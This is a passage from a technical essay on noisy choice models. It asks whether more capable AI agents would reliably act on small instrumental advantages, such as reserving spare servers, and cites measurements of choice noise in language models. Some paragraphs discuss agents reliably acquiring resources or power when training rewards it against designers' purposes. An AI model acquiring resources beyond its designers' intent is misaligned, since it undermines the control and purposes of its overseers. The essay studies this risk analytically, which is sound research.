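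Compte's predictions broadly agree with the observed claims when the penalty is small. They stay the same when all payoffs are multiplied by the same factor, which fits the experiments that found little effect of payoff size. But when the penalty is large, the predicted claims are too high, and small random errors in carrying out a choice are enough to remove the barrier. First-price auctions have no barrier unless the bidders' values are very close.

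The limit also depends on how players adjust. Compte acknowledges that slower adjustment would make play more stable and allow a higher β. An agent that could work out the equilibrium by reasoning, and trust the others to do the same, wouldn't need to pass through the unstable range. But for agents that learn from one another's recent behavior, β depends partly on the game, so the same agents could choose almost without error in one game and remain noisy in another, however much experience they had.

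## Sources of noise and the case that capability reduces it

Even when an agent chooses alone, its β can reflect several kinds of noise. An agent that reserves the spare server only 51% of the time may be misjudging failure rates, sometimes overlooking the option, or drawing its answers at random. Greater ability would reduce some of these sources more than others, so its effect on β depends on which sources contribute the most noise.

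| Source of noise | In the spare-server example | Would better reasoning reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random evaluation error | The agent's estimate of the server's value varies from one occasion to the next | Yes, often greatly |
| Limited search | The agent doesn't think of reserving | Yes, if the agent considers more plans or guesses better where to look |
| Sampling temperature | The software draws the answer at random from the model's distribution | Only indirectly |
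| Lapses | The agent means to reserve but skips the step | Only if the agent checks its work |
| Sensitivity to irrelevant features | The agent favors whichever plan appears first | Yes, if the agent recognizes that the feature is irrelevant |

Limited search differs from misjudgment because the agent never considers some of the options. In an example from Cundy and Filan, someone crossing a city chooses between walking and taking a taxi, and never thinks of borrowing a friend's bicycle, which might be fastest. An observer who assumed they had considered the bicycle might wrongly conclude that they enjoy sitting in taxis.

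Sampling temperature acts on the distribution the model produces. At a temperature of 1, a model whose log-odds for reserving are 0.05 reserves 51% of the time, and a model whose log-odds are 5 reserves 99% of the time. Better reasoning can therefore make the output less random at the same temperature. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives other reasons why a language model's results vary, including the format of the prompt and the random seeds used in training.

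One set of choice frequencies isn't enough to separate these sources, but other measurements help. Rewording the question reveals sensitivity to irrelevant features, and choices between options with very different expected utilities reveal lapses. Response times give some indication of how much evidence the agent gathered before choosing.

### Accumulating evidence

In the drift-diffusion model, an agent keeps a running total of evidence, X, which starts at zero. X drifts toward the better option at an average rate v, and random fluctuations add a variance of s² per unit of time. The agent chooses the better option if X reaches a first and the worse option if X reaches −a first. The probability of choosing the better option is

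P = 1 / [1 + exp(−2av/s²)].

The derivation uses the quantity exp(−2vX/s²). The drift lowers its average and the fluctuations raise it by the same amount, so the average stays at its starting value of 1. When the agent chooses, the quantity equals exp(−2av/s²) with probability P and exp(2av/s²) with probability 1 − P. Setting the probability-weighted average of these two values equal to 1 and solving for P gives the formula.

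If the drift is proportional to the margin, so that v = cΔ, the choice probability follows the softmax rule with β = 2ac/s². An agent can thus raise β by demanding more evidence (a larger a) or by getting clearer evidence (a larger c or a smaller s). The match is exact only if the agent starts midway between the bounds, as *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (2025) points out.

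Raising β by demanding more evidence makes decisions much slower than raising it by increasing the drift that a given margin produces. The average decision time is (a/v)(2P − 1), which is close to a²/s² when the margin is tiny. Suppose an agent with β = 10 wants to reserve the spare server 95% of the time, which requires a β of 589. To reach that by demanding more evidence, it must move the bounds 59 times as far apart and deliberate about 2,100 times as long. If a given margin instead produced 59 times as much drift, the agent would reach the same accuracy and decide about 40% sooner than it did at β = 10.

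Near a tie, β grows only with the square root of deliberation time. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2020) studies choices under a deadline, using a softmax rule whose noise depends on the time available. More time makes better options more likely to be chosen, and with unlimited time the agent always picks one of the best.

People seem to adjust how much evidence they demand. In *Empirical validation of the diffusion model for recognition memory*, the estimated threshold was 0.08 for participants told to answer quickly and 0.17 for those told to answer accurately. But the estimated drift was lower in the accuracy group (0.05 compared with 0.08), so the product of threshold and drift, which determines accuracy in the model, was only about a third higher. The simplest version of the model is also incompatible with data from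 both people and rats, according to *Different Forms of Variability Could Explain a Difference Between Human and Rat Decision Making*, so its formula is best treated as an approximation.

People also choose more noisily when noise is useful. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions*, had participants choose between two slot machines with unknown average payouts. The experimenters dictated the first four picks, then gave participants either one free choice or six. Participants' first free choice was noisier when they had six, since what they learned from it could improve the other five.

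Choices alone couldn't show whether these participants had demanded less evidence or had let the payouts influence them less. *Testing the Drift-Diffusion Model* (2019) gives formulas for telling the two apart using response times, which help because an agent with strong drift decides quickly as well as consistently. Feng and colleagues fitted choices and response times together and found that participants had done both, but the weaker influence of the payouts had by far the larger effect.

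An agent can require more evidence for some choices than for others. *Optimizing sequential decisions in the drift-diffusion model* (2018) analyzes an ideal observer that stops once it reaches a set degree of confidence. An agent that knew one of two plans was better by 0.005, but not which one, could set its bounds to be right 95% of the time. If the difference were 0.0025, it could be just as accurate by deliberating four times as long. No fixed β describes such an agent, because its β rises as the difference shrinks.

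Whether the extra deliberation is worthwhile depends on how many jobs the agent can use the answer for. Raising the probability of reserving from 0.5125 to 0.95 adds only about 0.0022 to one job's probability of success. If the deliberation uses resources worth more than that, the agent should accept the noise. If the agent can reuse the answer for a thousand jobs, the same deliberation adds about two expected successes.

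### Moving away from default behavior

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, attribute noisy choice to the cost of changing one's behavior. An agent starts with default probabilities π₀ for its options and changes them by deliberating. They assume that the cost of narrowing the possibilities to an event depends only on the event's probability, that less likely events cost more, and that the costs of successive steps add. Only a logarithm meets these conditions, so narrowing to an event with probability p costs −(ln p)/β. They compare this to compressing a gas with a piston, where each halving of the volume takes the same amount of work.

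The agent then chooses the probabilities P that maximize

Σ P(i)Uᵢ − (1/β) Σ P(i) ln[P(i)/π₀(i)].

The second sum is the relative entropy, which measures how far the agent has moved from its default behavior. The solution is the softmax rule with π₀ as its reference policy. (In a related derivation called rational inattention, the agent pays for information about its options.)

β measures how far the agent can afford to move. Suppose it reserves the spare server 1% of the time by default. Raising this to 50% increases expected utility by 0.49 × 0.005 = 0.00245 and requires a relative entropy of 1.61. At β = 10, that change would cost 0.161, so the agent makes a much smaller change, from 0.0100 to 0.0105. It moves all the way to 50% only when β is about 919.

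Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, describe a search procedure that produces exactly these probabilities:

1. Draw a candidate plan from the default distribution.
2. Accept it with probability exp[β(U − U\*)], where U is the plan's utility and U\* is the highest utility of any plan.
3. If the plan is rejected, draw another.

The agent draws an average of exp(βU\*) / Σ π₀(i) exp(βUᵢ) candidates. If nearly all plans are worthless and the best is worth 1, the sum is close to 1 and the agent draws about exp(β) candidates, so raising β by 1 multiplies the number of draws by about 2.7. The growth is exponential because a higher β makes the agent less likely to accept a worthless plan, and nearly all the plans it draws are worthless. The table assumes that one plan in a million succeeds and that the agent does not know which.

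| β | Average number of candidates drawn | Probability of choosing the good plan |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 148 | 0.00015 |
| 10 | 21,600 | 0.022 |
| 15 | 766,000 | 0.766 |
| 20 | 998,000 | 0.998 |

The number levels off near a million because an agent drawing plans at random finds the good one after about that many draws on average. The agent needs far fewer draws when good plans are common. Ortega and colleagues also simulated a million plans whose utilities were the squares of evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1, and the search effort grew roughly in proportion to β. By their formula, the agent needs about 19 candidates at β = 10 and 39 at β = 20. An agent with better default behavior can also reach the same result with fewer draws, since it starts its search in better places.

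The procedure fits the spare-server example less well. With only two plans, each equally likely by default, the agent never needs more than two draws on average, however high its β. The procedure also assumes that the agent can calculate the utility of any plan it draws, and such an agent would see that 0.905 is more than 0.900 and always reserve. This explanation of noise is therefore more convincing when there are too many plans to examine than when there are only two.

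Ortega and Braun also compare β to the number of draws made by an agent that keeps the best option it has seen. If each draw is equally likely to produce either of two plans, an agent that makes five draws has a 97% chance of seeing the better one. If it does, it chooses that plan whether the advantage is 0.005 or 0.000001. Limited search can therefore make an agent miss a good option, but it doesn't reduce the weight the agent gives to small differences between the options it has found.

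### Estimating a small advantage by simulation

Evaluation error behaves differently, because small advantages are the hardest to detect. Suppose the agent doesn't know either plan's chance of success, so it simulates the job many times with each plan and picks the one that succeeds more often.

The outcome of a single run has a variance of 0.905 × 0.095 ≈ 0.086 with the spare and 0.900 × 0.100 = 0.090 without it. With n runs of each plan, the estimated difference has a standard error of √(0.176/n). To pick the better plan 95% of the time, the agent needs about 19,000 runs of each, which makes the true difference of 0.005 equal to 1.645 standard errors. With eight runs of each, it reserves the spare with probability 0.512, like a softmax agent with β = 10.

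The agent can do far better by testing both plans on the same simulated events. In each pair of runs, the main machine either fails in both or works in both, so the results differ only when the spare rescues the job, which happens in 0.5% of pairs. In about 600 pairs, the agent has a 95% chance of seeing at least one rescue, which shows that the plan with the spare is better. If it guesses when it has seen none, it needs only about 460 pairs to choose correctly 95% of the time.

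Statisticians call this a paired comparison, and Wang recommends it for comparing language models on the same test questions. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of two typical models could reliably detect only differences of about 11 percentage points or more. Pairing the questions and averaging repeated answers lowered that minimum to between 2 and 4 points. Pairing alone usually only halves the variance in such tests. For the spare server, it reduces the variance about 35-fold because the two plans almost always succeed or fail together.

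If reserving also has a 0.4% chance of crashing the job, much of this benefit disappears. The margin falls to about 0.0014, and the agent now sees some pairs in which reserving saves the job and others in which reserving crashes it.

| Method | Work needed to choose correctly 95% of the time |
|---|---|
| Separate simulations | About 19,000 runs of each plan |
| Same simulated events for both plans | About 460 pairs |
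| Same simulated events, with a 0.4% risk of a crash | About 12,000 pairs |
| Understanding why a free spare helps | No simulation |

An agent that understands why the spare helps can choose without observing any runs. A free spare sometimes rescues the job and never harms it, so reserving one must be at least as good as not reserving one, whatever the failure rate. But if a reservation can crash the job, the agent has to know whether rescues are more common than crashes, which requires fairly accurate estimates of two small probabilities.

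### The argument that capability lowers noise

The case for expecting more capable agents to choose with less noise rests on four premises:

1. Evaluation error is a large part of effective noise.
2. Greater capability reduces evaluation error.
3. The other sources of noise do not grow enough to offset this.
4. The decisions that agents face do not become harder at the same rate.

If all four hold, a small instrumental advantage will affect a more capable agent's behavior more than a less capable agent's, even if both have the same goals.

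The first premise, that much of the noise comes from evaluating the options, is plausible for people. The Michigan inmates who judged rectangles made more mistakes when the two rectangles had different shapes, even though the difference in area was the same. Purely random output would not depend on shape, so much of the noise must have come from judging the areas. The premise is less secure for language models, because operators can add as much randomness to the output as they choose.

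For small advantages to become decisive, "a large part" of the noise also has to mean nearly all of it. Suppose an agent has β = 10 and its noise is the sum of independent disturbances, so their variances add. If evaluation error accounts for 90% of the variance, eliminating it raises β to about 32, and the agent reserves the server with probability 0.54. If the share is 99%, β rises to 100 and the probability to 0.62. For β to reach 589, where the agent reserves the server 95% of the time, evaluation error would have to account for about 99.97% of the variance. Even a modest amount of noise from other sources would keep a margin of 0.005 from determining behavior. Lapses are an exception, because they limit accuracy but let small margins have nearly full weight when no lapse occurs.

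The second premise has the strongest support from theory, though the size of the effect depends on how the agent uses its ability. Running ten times as many independent simulations, or accumulating evidence for ten times as long near a tie, multiplies β by only about 3.2. In a search through mostly worthless plans, ten times as many draws add only about 2.3 to β until the search is nearly exhaustive. Better methods can help much more. Pairing the simulations cuts the work about fortyfold, and an agent that understands the mechanism doesn't need to simulate at all. Capability therefore seems likely to reduce noise mainly through better methods and secondarily through more computation.

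Averaging answers reduces only the part of the error that differs between them. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) separate a model's errors into bias, the error of its typical answer, and variance, the scatter around that answer. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to each of a set of difficult science questions and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while the bias stayed the same. Fortuna and Bertalanič similarly found that averaging 30 copies of a model barely improved its estimates, because most of the errors were common to all the copies.

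Longer deliberation had mixed effects in the same experiments. Larger reasoning budgets improved accuracy and made errors slightly more consistent for most models. But when a model reasoned longer than usual about a question, its errors were less consistent. Both results may be true because a larger budget allows a model to reason more, whereas an unusually long answer may be a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong.

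Hägele and colleagues' main measure, error-incoherence, is variance as a share of total error, so it can rise while noise falls. If bias and variance each contribute 0.10 to the error, error-incoherence is 50%. If a better model reduces bias to 0.01 and variance to 0.04, error-incoherence rises to 80% even though variance has fallen by more than half. A high value therefore doesn't contradict the second premise.

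The third premise is harder to defend in general. Developers and users set the sampling temperature, so greater capability doesn't automatically change it. Agents may also lapse more often per task as they take on longer tasks. An agent with a 1% chance of lapsing at each step has a 63% chance of at least one lapse in 100 steps, though it may notice and correct some lapses. Hägele and colleagues add that variance tends to accumulate over a series of actions, and that agents in the real world often can't average several attempts because they can't undo their actions.

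Sensitivity to irrelevant features may also persist. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent gains in capability brought only small improvements in reliability across 15 models. Its tests include changes of wording, reordered data fields and tool failures. The overall reliability score combines many things besides noise in choosing, such as variation in cost, so it is only indirect evidence about β.

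Some noise may grow with capability because it is useful. The slot-machine participants chose more noisily when they could benefit from exploring, and a capable agent might do the same with unfamiliar options. Such an agent may also think of more alternatives. Under the softmax rule, if the number of rivals grows from 20 to 1,000, an option needs an extra advantage of 3.9/β to still be chosen half the time. These effects could easily cancel a small reduction in evaluation error, though they would have to be large to cancel a big one.

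The fourth premise depends on what people ask capable agents to do. If a new agent has 100 times as much computing power but its jobs take 100 times as much computation to simulate, it can run only as many simulations as its predecessor, so its estimates are just as noisy. The difficulty of planning can grow even faster. If each step offers ten alternatives, every additional step multiplies the number of possible plans by ten.

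The fourth premise is most plausible when the agent can judge an instrumental advantage without solving the whole task. Proving a theorem is much harder than converting an archive, but seeing that a free backup would protect the work is no harder for the theorem. In such cases, a more capable agent may reliably recognize a small advantage even while its attempts at the main task remain erratic. This is less likely if the advantage has drawbacks, such as a risk of angering the server's owners, because drawbacks may become harder to judge as the agent's situation becomes more complex.

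The argument is therefore strongest for small advantages that are easy to recognize and have no downside. It is weaker when the agent must weigh an advantage against risks or obligations, as it must for most of the more worrying ways of acquiring power.

### Errors in a consistent direction

Even if all four premises hold, an agent's estimates may be wrong, and lower noise makes the agent follow them more closely. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to models of noisy rationality because people's mistakes are often systematic. For example, people give too much weight to losses, misjudge very high and very low probabilities, and let an irrelevant starting number influence their estimates.

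Suppose the agent undervalues the spare server by 0.008 because it wrongly believes that reservations sometimes crash the job. The true margin is 0.005, but the agent acts on an estimated margin of −0.003. A higher β then makes the agent less likely to reserve the server.

A habit has a different effect, which Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' formula represents as a bias that adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. The bias comes from memory or from how noticeable an option is. The agent mostly follows it when there is little time to think, but more time gives the utilities more weight without changing the size of the bias. The table compares the two kinds of error, using a habit that lowers the log-odds of reserving by 2.

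| β | Probability of reserving, no bias | With a habit of not reserving | With the server undervalued by 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.512 | 0.125 | 0.493 |
| 100 | 0.622 | 0.182 | 0.426 |
| 1000 | 0.993 | 0.953 | 0.047 |

A less noisy agent eventually overcomes the habit, but it makes the valuation mistake more consistently. Pitis proves that a higher β, meaning less noise, never lowers an agent's actual return, but the proof assumes that the agent knows the true values of its actions. With the mistaken estimate in the table, the success rate falls slightly as β rises, from about 0.9025 to 0.9002.

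A small bias is enough to reverse a small margin, but a bias of 0.008 would hardly matter if the true margin were 0.5. Greater capability may reduce bias as well as noise. Halving this bias would raise the estimated margin to 0.001, so the agent would lean toward reserving again. Whether capability strengthens the effect of a small advantage therefore depends on whether the remaining bias is smaller than the advantage.

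Biases that differ between situations can also look like noise. An agent might undervalue a spare server in one data center and overvalue it in another, yet make the same choice every time in each. Pooling the choices from both would produce a low estimate of β. More samples would not correct these biases, but better information about each data center might.

The objection doesn't always count against concern about instrumental advantages, because an agent can also overvalue resources. Suppose an extra server would reduce expected utility by 0.003, but the agent overvalues it by 0.008. The agent then acts on a margin of +0.005, and at β = 1000 it takes the server 99.3% of the time. Training could create such a tendency by rewarding something other than what the designers intended. Hägele and colleagues worry that errors of this kind will dominate as more capable models pursue their training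 objectives more accurately. If an objective happened to reward acquiring resources, an agent might reliably acquire them even when they didn't serve its designers' purposes.

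## Noise measured in language models

To estimate how noisily a person chooses, researchers have to observe many choices. With many language models they can read the choice probabilities directly. Before a model writes a token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks token i with probability

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/τ) / [exp(z₁/τ) + exp(z₂/τ) + …],

where zᵢ is the token's logit and τ is the sampling temperature. This is the softmax rule, with logits in place of expected utilities and 1/τ in place of β.

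### Token sampling as a random utility model

Buchanan and Foster prove in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) that sampling a token this way is equivalent to adding a Gumbel disturbance, multiplied by τ, to each logit and choosing the token with the highest total. The mathematics is McFadden's, but economists who study people have to assume a distribution for the disturbances, whereas a language model's software generates them and its operator sets their size.

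The equivalence holds for any set of logits, so it doesn't show that a model has preferences. To connect logits with outcomes, Buchanan and Foster assume that

zᵢ = κVᵢ + ζ.

Vᵢ is the utility of the outcome that token i stands for, and κ converts units of utility into log-odds. The term ζ is the same for every token in a prompt, so it cancels from the log-odds between two answers. If the assumption is right, those log-odds are κΔ/τ, and κ/τ is the model's β.

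The assumption can easily fail, because training rewards a model for predicting text or producing well-rated answers, and neither requires its logits to be proportional to utility. Suppose 95% of the engineers in a model's training text reserve a spare server whenever one is free. A model that predicts this text accurately gives log-odds of 2.9 to reserving the server, whether doing so raises the chance of success by 0.005 or by 0.000001. Formatting habits also affect logits. When Buchanan and Foster asked Llama 3.1 70B to answer A or B, it put about a quarter of its probability on other tokens.

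An agent may also write hundreds of tokens before it acts, and randomly sampling any one of them can change what it does. The softmax rule therefore gives the exact probabilities for the next token, but it is only a hypothesis about how the agent chooses between outcomes.

### Portfolio choices by twelve models

Buchanan and Foster tested the hypothesis by asking twelve models to choose between two investment portfolios and answer with a single letter. The prompt stated each portfolio's expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent. They fitted the utility function

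V = μ − r(σ² + μ²),

where r measures risk aversion. (Their symbol for r is β, which here has nothing to do with inverse temperature.) For seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, they read the logits. For five proprietary models they sampled 20 answers to each prompt at τ = 1.

Models often favor an option because of its label or its place in the list. To correct for this, Buchanan and Foster presented each pair of portfolios twice, with the positions swapped. If the log-odds of choosing the option labeled A over the one labeled B are 1.5 in one order and 0.5 in the other, half the difference (0.5) comes from the portfolios and half the sum (1.0) comes from the label and position. They estimated κ for the open-weight models from the portfolio component only.

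All twelve models were risk-averse, but κ varied almost fortyfold. One example is a choice between a portfolio with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation and one with a 12% return and a 20% standard deviation. After the correction for position, the fitted values imply that Gemma 4 picks the second 99.95% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 53% of the time.

The table shows how often each model would choose an option that is better by 0.1 unit of utility, roughly the value of an extra 0.1 percentage point of expected return. It also shows κ converted to a scale on which the worst portfolio in the experiment has a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, and the result of applying the converted value, β, to the spare server.

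| Model | κ | Chooses the option better by 0.1 unit | β on a 0-to-1 scale | Probability of reserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 0.501 | 1.5 | 0.502 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.502 | 4.5 | 0.506 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.162 | 0.504 | 4.6 | 0.506 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.249 | 0.506 | 9.1 | 0.511 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.284 | 0.507 | about 8 | 0.510 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.311 | 0.508 | 7.4 | 0.509 |
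| GPT-4o | 0.381 | 0.510 | about 13 | 0.516 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.510 | about 10 | 0.513 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.488 | 0.512 | about 13 | 0.516 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.632 | 0.516 | 15.5 | 0.519 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.044 | 0.526 | about 28 | 0.535 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.482 | 0.537 | 41 | 0.551 |

Half of these models have a β within the rough range of 2 to 12 estimated for people in the laboratory. Even Gemma 4 would reserve the spare server only 55% of the time if its β were the same for servers as for portfolios. These figures apply to immediate one-letter answers at τ = 1, and an operator can change them by adjusting τ. If only utility affected Gemma 4's logits, its β at τ = 0.1 would be 410 and it would reserve the server 89% of the time.

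κ was higher for the larger model in both open-weight families with two sizes, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3. The proprietary models show no such pattern. GPT-4o had a lower κ than GPT-4o mini, although the gap is less than twice its standard error and disappears on the 0-to-1 scale. Claude 4.6 Sonnet had a lower κ than the lighter Claude 4.5 Haiku, and that gap is well outside sampling error.

Sonnet's low κ may reflect patterns that the fitted formula leaves out rather than more random choice. The formula explained Sonnet's choices worst of all, and when both portfolios were identical, Sonnet picked the same position almost every time. The formula allows only one constant position effect, and any regularity it leaves out flattens the fitted curve and lowers κ. This is clearer in the open-weight models, whose logits are fixed once the prompt is fixed, so every deviation from the fitted line is systematic.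 On a random selection of portfolio pairs, the formula explained only 48% to 71% of the variation in position-corrected log-odds, compared with 89% to 98% on the pairs that Buchanan and Foster selected to make estimation precise.

Training can also change κ directly. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to follow a nearly risk-neutral utility function with a κ of 1. On new portfolios, its estimated κ was 1.001, up from 0.039, which raises β on the 0-to-1 scale from 1.5 to about 16. Targets of 2 and 4 produced estimates of 2.003 and 3.991. The training covered only portfolio choices, so the model might be as noisy as before in other choices. Still, developers can apparently make an agent less noisy in a particular task without using a more capable model.

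### Position and irrelevant options

When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower standard deviation, every model favored it. The open-weight models did so in both orders in all 1,260 pairs that Buchanan and Foster used to study position. These results don't show whether models give special weight to a tiny, visible improvement, as people do, because the returns differed by whole percentage points. One point is worth about 0.04 on Gemma 4's 0-to-1 scale, several times the spare server's 0.005.

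Position mattered more as the options came closer in value. It determined the open-weight models' choice in none of the dominance pairs, 14% of the pairs that traded return against risk, and 42% of the pairs designed to be equally good. Buchanan and Foster write in their main text that position bias has no economic consequence because it appears only when the portfolios are identical, but the 14% figure in their appendix contradicts this.

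The expected-utility margin needed to offset a model's average position effect is that effect divided by the model's β. For Gemma 4, which generally favored the second position, the margin is 0.014. For the other open-weight models it is between 0.04 and 0.13, or 8 to 25 times the spare server's advantage. Lowering the sampling temperature doesn't reduce this margin, because it multiplies the effects of utility and position by the same factor. At a temperature near zero, a model with one of these position effects would reserve the server whenever that option was in the favored position and never otherwise.

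Buchanan and Foster also let four models reason in writing before they answered. The table applies the same conversion to those results.

| Model | β, immediate answer | β, with reasoning | Margin that offsets position, immediate answer | Margin that offsets position, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 5.3 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 4.5 | 7.8 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.1 | 10.7 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
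| Qwen 3 8B | 7.4 | 15.9 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

Reasoning raised β in all four models, but it raised the position effect even more. These small models became less noisy in the softmax sense, but a small difference in expected utility became less able to decide their choice.

The average position effect is a rough summary, because for Qwen 3 8B it favored the first option in the selected pairs but the second option in randomly drawn ones. The wording of the prompt also affected κ. Qwen 3 8B's κ was 0.311 with the original wording, and 0.326 and 0.186 with two other phrasings of the same question. Llama 3.1 8B's κ was 0.039 with the original wording, and 0.020 and 0.030 with the other two.

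Adding an irrelevant option also changed the odds between the original options. Within a single prompt, token sampling satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives exactly, but adding an option changes the prompt, so the model recomputes every logit. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than the other two in both return and risk, and measured how far the odds between the original two moved. The average score corresponds to multiplying or dividing the odds by about 15 for Gemma 4, but only by about 1.2 for Llama 3.1 8B. The same change in utility moves the log-odds much further when κ is high, so Llama's smaller factor doesn't make it the steadier evaluator. In units of utility, the shift is about 1.8 for Gemma 4 and 4.2 for Llama.

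A few sets of three portfolios produced preference cycles. Qwen 3 8B produced cycles in about 4% of the cases that could reveal one. Sampling noise can't be the cause, because Buchanan and Foster compared the model's logits and drew no samples. The highest rate, 14% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, is harder to interpret because each of its comparisons used sampled answers.

### Matching pennies

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) gave six models the asymmetric matching pennies game that Goeree and Holt had used with students. The row player (Row) receives a base prize u for a mismatch, 2u for matching on Bottom and Right, and ku for matching on Top and Left. Foster set the multiplier k to 2, 4 or 8 and the base prize to a hypothetical $10, $100 or $1,000. In the Nash equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time at every k.

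Each situation had 12 versions, which differed in the letters naming the actions and the order in which the prompt listed the actions. The table shows how often the models played Top as Row when they could reason before choosing.

| Model | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.0% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 50.3% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 50.1% | 97.2% | 96.9% |
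| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49.7% | 98.6% | 95.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 49.7% | 97.8% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 48.9% | 63.9% | 98.9% |

The models responded strongly to their own prize, as the students had, and their choices were nearly deterministic. In 65 of the 72 prompts with k = 4 or k = 8, Gemma 4 played Top as Row in all 40 replies. But the experiment doesn't show how the models choose when expected payoffs differ only slightly. Against an opponent who tosses a coin, Top and Bottom both pay 1.5u on average when k = 2, but Top pays 2.5u when k = 4.

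Multiplying the base prize by ten never moved a model's average choice rate by more than 4.4 percentage points. The reasoning models' rates were mostly too close to 0% or 100% to change much, but the rates for immediate answers were often much closer to 50% and also moved by no more than 4.4 points. A model with a fixed β per dollar that chose the better action 65% of the time at $10 would choose it 99.8% of the time at $100, if it expected the same play from its opponent.

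The result instead fits noise that grows with the range of payoffs, as in contextual utility. It would also fit a model that treats the dollar amounts only as numbers in a puzzle. Some amounts did affect play, but without any trend. When Gemma 4 answered immediately as Column with k = 8, it played Left in 21% of replies at $10, 40% at $100 and 25% at $1,000.

At k = 2, almost every reply picked whichever action the prompt listed first. As Row, Gemma 4 did so in all 1,440 replies, Qwen3.8 in 1,432 and Nemotron in 1,438, and each of the three proprietary models did so in at least 348 of 360. Foster listed each action first equally often, so the shares in the table are close to 50%, as they would be if every model had randomized evenly.

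Copies of the same model did not always agree on ties. Playing Column at k = 2 is an equally balanced choice, but two copies of Gemini given the same prompt agreed only 50% of the time, and two copies of Qwen3.8 agreed 58% of the time. Nemotron's copies still always agreed.

The written reasoning suggests another way models settle ties. Foster read 20 replies that Haiku gave when playing Column, ten for each action. When Haiku chose Right, it cited that action's larger weight in the equilibrium, and when it chose Left, it broke the tie by the players' joint earnings. If the stated reasoning reflects how Haiku decides, its answers varied because it used different tie-breaking arguments, and the variation is weak evidence of how precisely it compares payoffs.

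### A fixed quirk is not softmax noise

A preference for the first option can produce the same average choice rate as noise, but a small utility advantage then affects choices very differently. Suppose a deterministic agent adds 0.02 to the utility of whichever plan is listed first, and half the prompts list reserving the spare server first. The table compares this agent with a softmax agent that has β = 10 and no position effect.

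| Advantage of reserving | Softmax agent, either order | Deterministic agent, reserving listed first | Deterministic agent, reserving listed second | Deterministic agent, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.005 | 0.5125 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.03 | 0.574 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The softmax agent responds a little to any advantage, whereas the deterministic agent ignores an advantage of 0.005 and always acts on one of 0.03, like Luce's agent with a threshold. A researcher who estimated β for the deterministic agent from the average at 0.005 would get zero and wrongly predict indifference at 0.03.

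Repeating a question does not average out a deterministic agent's sensitivity to option order. Swapping the order reveals it, because the deterministic agent's answers reverse while a softmax agent's answers stay mixed.

Real prompts differ in more than order, and each letter, number or phrase may shift the choice slightly. If these effects vary smoothly across a large set of prompts, the average choice rate rises smoothly with the margin, as in a random utility model. Each prompt then has a fixed disturbance, which stays the same when the model receives that prompt again. A β estimated from varied prompts can therefore predict how often an advantage decides the choice across many situations, but not how an agent will behave in one situation that keeps recurring.

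A source of real randomness can remove the quirk. In another condition, Foster offered the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. Gemma 4 used it in 98% of decisions at k = 2, where the options looked tied, but in only 7% at k = 4 and k = 8, where one option looked better. With the tool available, its copies agreed 50% of the time on the tied choice and still played Top as Row more than 96% of the time at the higher values of k.

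Models are poor at producing randomness without such a tool. When Foster told them to choose one action with a stated probability, and the probabilities were unequal, Haiku, Gemini, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 picked the more likely action every time after reasoning. When the stated probability was one half and the models could see their previous choices, five of the six mostly alternated. All 48 of Gemma 4's ten-choice sequences contained exactly five of each action. Calculations that treat repeated choices as independent therefore need care when an agent can see its previous choices. Alternation makes long runs of one action less likely than they would be with independent draws, while a fixed tendency to favor one action makes them more likely.

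### What sampling temperature changes

The same temperature can produce very different amounts of noise. Foster had models play matching pennies with immediate answers and measured how often a model gave the less common of its two answers to the same prompt. This rate would be 50% for a fair coin in a very long series.

| Model | Less common answer, τ = 0.25 | Less common answer, τ = 1 | Picks the first-listed action, τ = 0.25 | Picks the first-listed action, τ = 1 |
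|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.5% | 4.5% | 79.0% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 9.3% | 28.9% | 64.6% | 58.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.4% | 36.1% | 49.4% | 49.9% |

Even at τ = 1, Gemma 4 was more consistent than either of the other models at τ = 0.25, so temperature can't serve as a common scale of noise across models. Nemotron split evenly between positions but had a letter bias, strongly preferring Z to W whichever action each stood for.

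Huang, Xia and Kong (2026), in *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response*, estimated β for GPT-4o mini at three temperatures. They described two boxes of red and blue balls, gave the probability that someone had picked each box, and reported the color of a ball drawn from the picked box. The model briefly wrote out its calculation and then named the more likely box. They ran 400 such scenarios 20 times each. With a right answer worth 1 and a wrong one worth −1, they modeled the log-odds of naming the left box as

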